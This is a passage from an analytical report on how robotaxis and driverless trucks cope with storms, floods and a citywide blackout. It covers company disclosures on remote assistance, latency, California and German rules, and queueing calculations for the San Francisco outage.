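Tropical Storm Arthur made landfall near Galveston in June, and Tropical Storm Edouard came ashore near the border between Texas and Louisiana on 1 September. One weather station in southeastern Texas recorded nearly 18 inches of rain from Edouard, and several roads flooded. Waymo had opened its Houston service to everyone only 12 days before Edouard (Waymo, 2026). There is little public information about how it operated its cars there during either storm, including when it withdrew them and whether any got stuck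 on the way back.

### Trucks in Texas, Teslas and Chinese typhoons

Aurora took a more restrictive approach with its driverless trucks. Weather limited their operation in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. A truck travelling between Dallas and Houston needs acceptable conditions along about 240 miles of road for roughly four hours, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how often Texas had dangerous weather.

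A simple calculation shows how local limits add up. Suppose that the route crosses eight areas, each of which has a 5% chance of unacceptable weather during the trip. If the areas were independent, the chance of trouble in at least one would be:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Bad weather often hits neighbouring areas at the same time, which lowers the figure, but forecasts are uncertain and operators have to leave a margin, which raises it. A robotaxi on a three-mile trip can often wait for a shower to pass, while a long-distance truck has to handle whatever weather it meets on the way. Because 40% is a lot of working time for an expensive vehicle to lose, Aurora had a strong commercial reason to widen its weather limits. That makes it more important to measure how its trucks perform in rain.

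Tesla's robotaxis operate in two of the same Texas cities, Houston and Dallas, according to InnovationMap. The clearest official evidence about Tesla in poor visibility concerns its driver-assistance software. In October 2024, American regulators opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The drivers were responsible for watching the road, so the cases don't directly show how a driverless Tesla would behave. But for both kinds of system, they raise the question of whether software that relies mainly on cameras can detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough.

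Chinese robotaxis operate in coastal cities that typhoons hit regularly, including Shenzhen and Guangzhou, but their operators have released little about driving in those storms. When Typhoon Ragasa approached in September 2025, Shenzhen closed schools and businesses and halted much of its public transport. A robotaxi company has little choice but to pause service in a city that has shut down, and would have few passengers if it continued. A clean safety record during a typhoon could therefore mean only that the cars were not running.

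### How human drivers compare

People also drive into floodwater, often after seeing it. Floods kill roughly 100 people in the United States in a typical year, and the National Weather Service estimates that more than half of those deaths involve vehicles. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so there is about one such death per 60 billion miles.

If each of the 3,791 recalled systems drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover about 190 million miles annually. At human drivers' rate of flood deaths, it would average one such death about every 300 years. Waymo's lack of flood deaths is therefore almost no evidence that its cars handle floods better than people do.

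A fairer comparison would count how often drivers, human or automated, enter dangerous water when they reach it. Human drivers who turn back mostly go unrecorded, but a city could still compare robotaxis with other cars on the same streets during the same storm. Suppose that 2 of 200 robotaxis got stuck, along with 50 of 100,000 human-driven cars. The rates would be 1% and 0.05%, a twentyfold difference. This estimate would be far more informative than the national death rate, though it would be rough, with only two stranded robotaxis, and would need adjusting for where the cars were and how long they were on the road.

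Fleets have an advantage over individual drivers because their operators can update many cars at once. After San Antonio, Waymo changed the operating limits of every affected car on the same day, while the National Weather Service has to persuade each motorist separately not to drive through water. But central control also means that if Waymo's system underestimates a storm, hundreds of cars may stay out together, whereas human drivers will make a wider range of decisions.

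### Safe statistics from parked cars

Pausing service in storms protects passengers and cars, but it also makes a fleet's safety statistics harder to interpret, because the company chooses which conditions its record includes. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

Suppose that human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 20 in storms, and drive 1% of their miles in storms. Their overall rate is:

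0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.18 crashes per million miles

A robotaxi fleet that drove as well as humans in ordinary weather but parked during every storm would have a rate of 2.00 and appear 8% safer than human drivers. Even if its true rate in storms were 60, its published rate would still be 2.00, because it would never drive in them. If it drove in the same mix of weather as humans, its rate would be 2.58, about 18% worse than theirs.

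The 8% would be a real benefit if the passengers stayed at home. If they drove themselves or hired a human driver, they could still crash, but the crash would be counted in someone else's statistics. During the San Francisco pause, some people probably cancelled their trips and others found another car. Nobody can say how many crashes the pause prevented without knowing how many people did each.

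Crash data can also miss storm failures because a car that blocks a lane without hitting anything might not count as a crash, even if it delays an ambulance. The Los Angeles Times found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles in federal data caused no injuries. That finding covers incidents Waymo reported, and it can't be used to judge how the cars would perform in a storm from which Waymo withdrew them.

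Companies could reduce this problem by publishing three figures alongside their crash rates:

- miles driven at different rainfall rates, including miles without passengers
- hours of service lost to weather in each city
- cars that entered floodwater or blocked a road, whether or not they crashed.

Researchers could then compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same conditions. They could also tell whether fewer flood incidents resulted from better driving or from keeping more cars parked.

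### Pausing now and learning to drive in bad weather

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, supported the May pauses as responsible in the short term. But he told TTNews that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". People still have to get to work when it rains, and hospitals stay open during thunderstorms.

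His argument is strongest for ordinary bad weather. Nobody expects a taxi to cross a causeway during a Category 4 hurricane, when bus services stop too. But in the days before landfall, a household without a car may need a ride inland while the roads are still dry, and a fleet that withdrew at the first forecast could not help. A city that included robotaxis in an evacuation plan would need a firm commitment from the company about when service would end, and other transport in case it ended early.

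Parked cars also record no moving water, stranded traffic or flooded junctions. Smith said that Waymo would need more data from these situations, probably through "a lot of driving, or supervised manual driving". While a human drives, the automated system can process the sensor data and plan what it would do without controlling the car. Engineers can then check whether the system would have stopped the car.

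Much of this work can happen at the edge of a flood, because the most important skill is recognising the water and avoiding it. The driver can record what deep water looks like from 50 metres away without entering it. If 20 cars each worked for six hours in a storm and approached flooded streets four times an hour, they would record 480 approaches. If the software made the right decision every time, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.6%, before correcting for all the approaches coming from one storm.

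This approach is also limited because, as in other open-loop tests, the software's mistakes can't build up, and the human driver may choose safer streets than the software would. Sending staff out in a hurricane just to collect data would be hard to justify, and heavy summer downpours offer many of the same scenes with less wind and debris.

Waymo is already taking a staged approach to snow. It launched service in Denver in September but is still testing its cars in winter conditions, the Los Angeles Times reported. Its new Ojai taxis are meant to perform better in bad weather. Waymo told AccuWeather that it was also limiting access to places where flash flooding could occur, which is sensible while its driving software is unreliable around water. Over the next few years, service pauses should become shorter and cover smaller areas, and fewer cars should get stuck. If fewer cars get stuck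 only because the pauses get longer, Waymo will have improved its forecasting and parking but not its driving in storms.

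## What remote operators can do: company disclosures and driving experiments

A robotaxi that stops in front of a flooded street can alert a remote assistant, who can look through its cameras and suggest another route. Companies have published explanations and videos of how this works, but few figures. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent detailed questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The collected replies open with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) adds the companies' answers to follow-up questions.

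Lawyers and public-policy staff wrote most of the companies' replies to a senator who wants tighter rules. The letters are good evidence of what the systems allow remote staff to do, but much weaker evidence of how well the staff do it.

### One request from start to finish

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if its driving software could proceed without help. The system assigns the request to an available remote agent who is trained and certified for that type of question. Simple tasks include checking whether the car is empty or clean, while a harder one is suggesting a path around an obstacle.

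An agent answers within seconds on average. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and according to Waymo's letter it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anybody answers. If an answer arrives in time, the car can use or reject it. The agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car, so nobody watches one car throughout its trip.

Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed rejoining traffic, and the car did.

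A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and deals with police, riders and tow trucks. After a Waymo car hit a student who was on foot in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A driving system alone could not easily have described the situation to an emergency operator.

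Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported in February that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. So few people can support so many cars only if the cars need help at different times. During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, many cars needed help at once.

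Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. A car at 40 mph travels 2.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 4.5 metres in 250. Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the overseas figure is two-thirds higher. Light takes about 60 milliseconds to travel through 12,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so distance probably explains more than half of the 100-millisecond difference.

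An extra tenth of a second matters little in remote assistance when the agent takes several seconds to answer. The slowest messages are a greater concern. Half of all messages take longer than the median, and Waymo did not disclose its worst case.

### Moving a stuck car

Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars, but they may take control only when a car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

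The low speed makes the delay much easier to manage. At 10 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds and needs about 2.5 metres to brake on a wet road. It could reach a higher street 200 metres away in 45 seconds, which might save it from rising water. Tesla's system checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands. This precaution is sensible, but it could block the rescue if the storm has weakened the phone signal.

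Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has developed a tool that comes close. An agent on the Event Response Team can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and fully onto the shoulder. Moving 10 metres this way would take 11 seconds. As of February, staff had used the tool only in training.

The other five companies rule out remote driving. Interiano, writing for Aurora, presents this partly as a security measure, because a hacker can't use remote steering commands to control a truck that doesn't accept them. The drawback is that someone has to go to the truck if its own system can't move it.

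### When the link fails

The table combines the letters with the companies' later answers to Markey's office.

| Company | Can staff drive remotely? | One-way latency | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | No | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not described |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
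| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Comes to a "safe state" |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not described |
| Waymo | No, but has the 2 mph tool | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over without help |

Five of the companies therefore rely on the car to find a safe place by itself. That is the right design for a lost phone signal on an ordinary day, but in a hurricane the signal may fail while heavy rain hides the edge of the road and water covers the shoulder. No company described what its cars would do then. Motional says that if remote help can't resolve a problem, the car stays where it is and field staff may go out to it. A flood could block the staff as well as the car.

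Several companies have backup centres. If one of Waymo's four sites fails, the system automatically reassigns its work to another. This would keep remote assistance running if a hurricane struck one centre, but it would not help a car in an area where the phone masts had failed.

### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help. Waymo also withheld its operating manuals, its ratio of operators to vehicles and the exact limits on what staff may do, citing commercial secrecy. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said companies hide the numbers because disclosing them would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are.

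Waymo's staffing figures set a rough upper limit on how often its agents answer requests from its cars. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, the company has 11,760 agent-hours a week, during which its cars drive about 4 million miles, or 340 miles per agent-hour. If the agents never paused, they could give one answer every 2.8 miles at 30 seconds per answer, or one every 11 miles at two minutes per answer. The true rate must be lower because agents spend some time waiting, and the figures are also consistent with one answer every 1,000 miles.

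Waymo argues that people can learn little about its driving system from the number of requests, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the company can't publish the number of times an agent's answer changed what a car did.

Motional disclosed slightly more in its letter. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved steering around unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. Without the total number of interactions, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall comes from fewer requests about obstacles and how much from more requests about other things. After a hurricane, fallen branches and abandoned cars could make obstacles a common problem again.

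### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of that safeguard. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

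The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a self-driving car that drove past a school bus whose stop arms were still extended, after a remote agent in Michigan answered "No". Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

The car's first decision was right, and the remote agent's answer led it to a worse one. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation, given the agent's location. A slow connection is also doubtful, since the car had stopped and was waiting for the answer. The NTSB has not determined the cause. It later added a similar incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another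 event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

The cyclist and the bus present different problems for a car. It can reject a path through a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But when a car asks what an object is, it has no confident answer of its own to set against the agent's. Suppose the car puts the chance that the bus is loading at 60%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading becomes:

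(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

A car that gave its agents' answers this much weight would drive on. Waymo has not said how its software weighs an answer against its own estimate, but any system that gives human advice enough weight to be useful will sometimes follow bad advice. The car could ask a second agent when a wrong answer could be deadly, or it could stay stopped until the stop arms fold away, which would mean some unnecessary waiting.

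### Steering with delayed video

A simple model shows why delay matters so much in remote driving. Let y be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, k the strength of the driver's corrections and τ the round-trip delay. The driver steers back towards the centre at a sideways speed proportional to the distance on the screen, which is τ seconds old:

dy/dt = −k × y(t − τ)

With no delay, the car returns to the centre without overshooting. Once k × τ exceeds about 0.37, it overshoots and weaves before settling. Above about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last and the car leaves the lane. If k is 2 per second, weaving starts at a delay of 0.18 seconds and the driver loses control at 0.79 seconds. Halving the speed halves the sideways movement from a given steering angle, which doubles both delay limits. The real limits are lower because the driver also needs time to react and the car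 needs time to respond.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) delayed the camera images reaching an automatic lane-keeping controller and found that its performance did not decline in a straight line as the delay grew. No human took part in the test. People can anticipate a bend and steer early, which a simple controller can't, but they also get tired and overcorrect.

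Markey's office says a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters*, a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. A single threshold is only a rough guide, since a car travels 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 9.4 metres at 70 mph. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

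It also matters which delay a company measures. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes people driving a vehicle over a real wireless network with a gaming steering wheel and pedals. Commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the vehicle, but information took about 300 to come back. Motional's figures show a similar imbalance. A company could make its system look faster by quoting only the command delay, which here was a third of the delay in the video its drivers depend on. The experimenters also tested command delays of 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds, which would bring the round trip to as much as 800. In the simple model, the driver loses control before the delay gets that long.

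### Braking, practice and workload

The clearest results from studies of human drivers concern braking. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studied remote drivers whose vehicles had a safety driver on board. The safety drivers intervened significantly more often when the remote driver had less than 200 kilometres of experience. Beginners braked late for traffic signs, and hard braking was among the most common problems. Drivers with more practice learned to brake early and used visual aids to judge distance, but still had trouble applying the right force at high speed. They reported that driving this way took extra mental effort.

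At 30 mph, a total delay of 400 milliseconds adds 5.4 metres to the distance a remotely driven car travels before it responds to something in front of it. A remote driver also can't feel the car slowing down, and a flat screen makes distance harder to judge.

Staff who drive remotely only in emergencies would be slow to reach the 200-kilometre figure. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, that distance would take more than 12 hours of continuous driving, or 1,000 rescues of 200 metres each. Tesla's staff may need far less practice, because moving a car a short distance at up to 10 mph is much easier than driving at normal speeds in traffic. Still, a person who uses the controls twice a year will be out of practice when a storm arrives, unless the company runs regular drills.

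Better displays could help with the narrow view from a car's cameras. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) tested combining sensor data to give the driver a bird's-eye view. Eighteen people drove a full-size vehicle around an obstacle course three times, with a different display each time. One task was to stop exactly at a line, which is difficult when the driver can't see the front of the vehicle. The participants rated their workload and each display's usability. Their average age was 24, only five had relevant experience, and the tests took place in steady weather and good light.

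Other experiments also tested operators under favourable conditions. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of guiding a vehicle through roadworks, with 23 mostly young participants. It left out latency and describes its data as a best-case baseline. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) varied the delay from 0 to 500 milliseconds while recording brain activity. But its participants steered a small mobile robot, and a mistake with a robot is much less serious than one with a car in traffic.

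Packet loss is another gap. A network sends video in small packets, and the neural-network study could not separate the effect of losing some of them from the effect of delay. Even a low loss rate can spoil many images. If each video frame takes 20 packets and the network loses 1% of them at random, the share of damaged frames is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

When video packets go missing, the system can resend them, which adds delay, or show a damaged picture. Many video formats build each frame from the previous one, so a single error can stay on the screen for several frames.

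### What a remote person adds in a storm

A remote assistant sees a flood through the car's cameras, including any water on the lenses. If muddy water hides the road surface from those cameras, the assistant can't see how deep it is either. The assistant's video is usually worse than the original images, because the system compresses it to fit the connection, and rain and moving water are difficult to compress.

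The assistant can add knowledge. They may recognise that a line of abandoned cars, or a person wading up to their knees, means the water is too deep to drive through. They can check a flood map or radar, telephone the police, or look at images from another car two streets away. They can also tell a passenger to get out and walk uphill, which may be the most useful instruction if water is rising around a parked car. These advantages depend on what information the company gives its staff. Agents at Motional and Zoox can see the car's surroundings and what it plans to do, but neither company says whether they also have flood maps or weather radar.

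A car should also give less weight to an assistant who can't see well. Suppose the car estimates a 60% chance that the water ahead is too deep, and the assistant says it is shallow. If assistants are right 98% of the time, the chance that the water is too deep falls to 3%, as in the school bus example. If rain on the lens reduces their accuracy to 80%, the chance falls only to 27%, and the car should stay where it is. To adjust for this, the company has to measure how accurate its assistants are in heavy rain, and none of the seven has published this figure.

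The phone network may fail before a remote operator can help. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a connection reliable enough to base safety on, even in ordinary use. A second phone network helps, but much less if both fail together. If each network is down 10% of the time, and half of that comes from power cuts that hit both at once, a car has no connection at least 5% of the time, compared with 1% if the failures were unrelated. After a hurricane, most failures could have a shared cause. Satellite links don't depend on local masts, but heavy rain can weaken the signal.

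Remote staff are therefore most useful early in a storm, while the phone network still works and the roads are passable. They can send cars back to the depot, keep them off low-lying streets and get passengers somewhere safe. Once the network is down, the cars have to operate without their help. Remote pilots face a similar problem with aircraft.

### Rules for remote staff

California has the most detailed American rules. The state adopted them on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* reports that the emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July.

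The rules require more of remote drivers than of remote assistants. A remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence, no at-fault injury crash in that time and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs training for each type of request and "a valid driver's license". The text doesn't specify an American licence, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines may be able to continue.

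Other provisions, which bear more directly on storms, come from the California DMV. It requires driverless test fleets to have a redundant communications network and a plan for losing the link. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and a company has two minutes to act on an official's message to clear an avoidance area. But the rules for remote assistants set no maximum latency, and a company can't direct a disconnected car out of the area.

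Germany's ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The remote driver must be physically in Germany, be at least 21 years old, work for the vehicle's keeper and have held a European licence for three years. Training has to cover latency and driving in different weather. The official text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), also defines delay as the distance in metres that the vehicle travels without the driver's control, which is more informative than milliseconds because it accounts for speed. *Teleoperation Takes the Wheel*, a blog post by Soliton Systems, which sells remote-driving technology, puts the limit for video latency at 200 milliseconds, or 2.8 metres at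 50 km/h.

One weakness of the ordinance is its treatment of extreme weather. When officials decide whether an area is suitable for remote driving, they must disregard defects that appear only through force majeure or in exceptional circumstances, so a street that floods only in an extraordinary storm could qualify. Officials can suspend the approval while an area temporarily fails the requirements, but they would have to do so before the street floods.

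The United States has no comparable federal standard. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance when he released his findings on 31 March. His office said in *Markey Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies’ Use of Remote Assistance Operators* (2026) that he would soon introduce a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, latency and reporting. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless trucks to work from the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). That bill was still before Congress in May. Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would override state laws on automated vehicles, potentially including California's. A House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

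A rule on location would shorten the delay a little, but it would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the agent was already in the country. Markey's earlier AV Safety Data Act, introduced on 29 January, might do more for safety in storms. It would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stops (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). If those reports included the time and place of each stop, researchers could compare them with records of rainfall and phone outages to find out how often cars became stranded when remote help was unavailable.

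## When a whole fleet needs help at once: the San Francisco blackout and similar failures

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark in nearly a third of the city, where 829 Waymo cars drove at some point between noon and 11 p.m. So many of the cars sent requests for help to remote staff that responses were delayed, and some cars waited at junctions.

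The blackout is the closest observed example of what a hurricane would do to the traffic signals, depots and remote support that a robotaxi service depends on. It was milder than a hurricane. The city had no hurricane winds or storm surge, and only thousands of customers still lacked power two days later.

### How the day went

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

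The table draws on the account Waymo (2026) gave to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January and the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive come from *CA* (2026), a *San Francisco Chronicle* story reprinted by Mass Transit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | First dark signals detected |
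| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start phoning its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal |
| 5:32 p.m. | City tells companies to keep cars away from a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor texts Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine there |
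| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service |
| 6–8 p.m. | City receives the most reports of robotaxi problems |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo texts the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The car at the substation and the dispatchers' early calls suggest that some cars were already causing problems, though a few blocked streets are much less serious than a fleet-wide backlog.

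Waymo still had cars on the streets after it suspended the service. Its staff told a city hearing on 2 March that it had let passengers finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Empty cars still had to cross junctions where the signals were out on the way to the depot, or find somewhere to park. Before a hurricane, an operator would need to bring its cars in while the signals still worked.

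### Stops, cars and retrievals

The published figures for the blackout seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars. SFCTA, the county transport authority, mistakenly described these stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

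Some of those stops were ordinary waits in traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, they would equal at most about 23% of the crossings.

In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with somebody retrieving the car, which matches SFCTA's figure. The city's estimate of up to 64 comes from rounding the remaining share to 4%. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* described 63 cars stopped in intersections, but Waymo's total includes cars that had parked out of the way.

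Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city's records show at least four. Four is the better minimum because the crews documented those cases.

The city also identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one service ran 41 minutes late. The true number of incidents was probably much higher, since staff were too busy to record every one.

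It is still unclear how long the cars blocked traffic. Waymo initially withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the total three weeks later, but the total doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop on a quiet street from a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance. In February, the city said it still had no access to the times and locations of the stops.

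### The burden on emergency crews

San Francisco's 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, 43% more than average, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. Dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m., spending a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on them. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

The delays affected emergencies. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the fire near Grant Avenue, another Waymo car blocked a fire crew. A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told companies to avoid the area.

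Firefighters who meet a stuck robotaxi first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car either, the company can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. During a disaster, this procedure takes firefighters away from their work when they have more of it to do, though it may be reasonable for one car on a normal day. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo.

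The hotline had also failed six months earlier. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting effective help, and the mayor had to text the company. Waymo could fairly say that the scale of the blackout was new, but it already had evidence that its hotline might not work in an emergency.

### Four explanations

Waymo attributes the jams to a backlog of confirmation requests. Its cars sent so many at once that the agents fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. The company says it introduced these requests out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

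CBS News reported instead that 5G service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. A complete loss of contact doesn't fit the evidence well, because disconnected cars could not have sent the surge of requests that Waymo described. A weak network could still have delayed some answers or cut off cars on particular streets. The public figures don't include each car's connection status, so outsiders can't tell how many stops network problems caused.

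Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't support so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. His view fits Waymo's account of the backlog, but he blames the company for letting it build up. In Waymo's defence, the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, but Waymo still took almost an hour to suspend service after the surge began, and dispatchers had been calling since about 3 p.m.

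William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the cars depended too much on people. He told the *Chronicle* that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to drive without the extra check. He also told CBS News that regulators had set the industry up for failure by requiring a 5G connection. That criticism is weaker, because requiring a connection doesn't force a car to wait for permission at a junction, and Waymo says it set up the checks itself.

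Riggs's main argument depends on how often the checks prevent a mistake. If an agent nearly always approves what the car was about to do, the check mostly adds delay, and the school bus case in Austin showed that an agent can also make things worse. But if agents stop one dangerous crossing in every 1,000, then without them 7,000 crossings in a single day would include seven dangerous ones. Waymo should be able to measure how often agents prevent mistakes from its own records.

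In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith questioned whether a car that pauses in traffic has reached a minimal risk condition. He has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE International's definition of the term. Without one, a company could argue that a car waiting in the middle of a junction is safe enough.

### How the queue forms

A simple calculation shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind. Suppose that N cars each drive for Z seconds between getting one answer and asking the next question, and that the agents together give X answers per second. If the agents are always busy, the cars get one answer each every N/X seconds. A car spends Z of those seconds driving and the rest waiting:

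wait = N/X − Z

The wait includes the time the agent takes to answer. Take 800 cars, which is close to the number in the outage area, and 70 agents, roughly the number Waymo has on duty worldwide. The other inputs are only illustrative. If each car asks a question after 120 seconds of driving and each answer takes 20 seconds, the agents give 3.5 answers per second:

800/3.5 − 120 ≈ 109 seconds

If each answer takes 60 seconds, the agents give 1.17 answers per second and the wait grows to over nine minutes. Tripling the answering time makes the wait five times as long, because all of the extra time in each cycle is spent waiting.

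On an ordinary day, the same 70 agents could be more than enough. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in December, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail. If each car needed 20 seconds of help after every 20 minutes of driving, an average of 41 agents would be busy at any moment. If the requests were independent of one another, that number would rarely rise above about 54.

A blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to request help. If each of the 800 cars there made a request after every two minutes of driving, they would need 114 agents. The other 1,700 cars would still need about 28, for a total of 142, twice the number on duty. Records from ordinary days don't show this risk, because on those days the cars' requests were largely unrelated.

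The table compares some ways to shorten the wait for the 800 cars, leaving out the rest of the fleet.

| Change | Wait with 20-second answers | Wait with 60-second answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 min 49 s | 9 min 26 s |
| Twice as many agents | Little or no queue | 3 min 43 s |
| Half as many cars | Little or no queue | 3 min 43 s |
| Each car drives 8 minutes between questions | Little or no queue | 3 min 26 s |

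If each answer took 60 seconds, Waymo would need 267 agents to keep up with the original demand. Paying that many people to wait for a rare emergency would be expensive, so it makes sense to reduce the number of questions as well.

These inputs are almost certainly harsher than the real conditions that evening. In the 20-second example, the agents would give 12,600 answers an hour, well above the roughly 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed all day. The real delays may have come from slower answers, a shortage of agents trained for that type of question, or requests bunched into short periods. Traffic jams could also have added to the backlog, since a waiting car blocks others, which may then ask for help too.

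The official count of stops can also miss a queue, because it includes only stops of at least 120 seconds. If every car in a fleet waited 109 seconds at every dark junction, the fleet would report no stops.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

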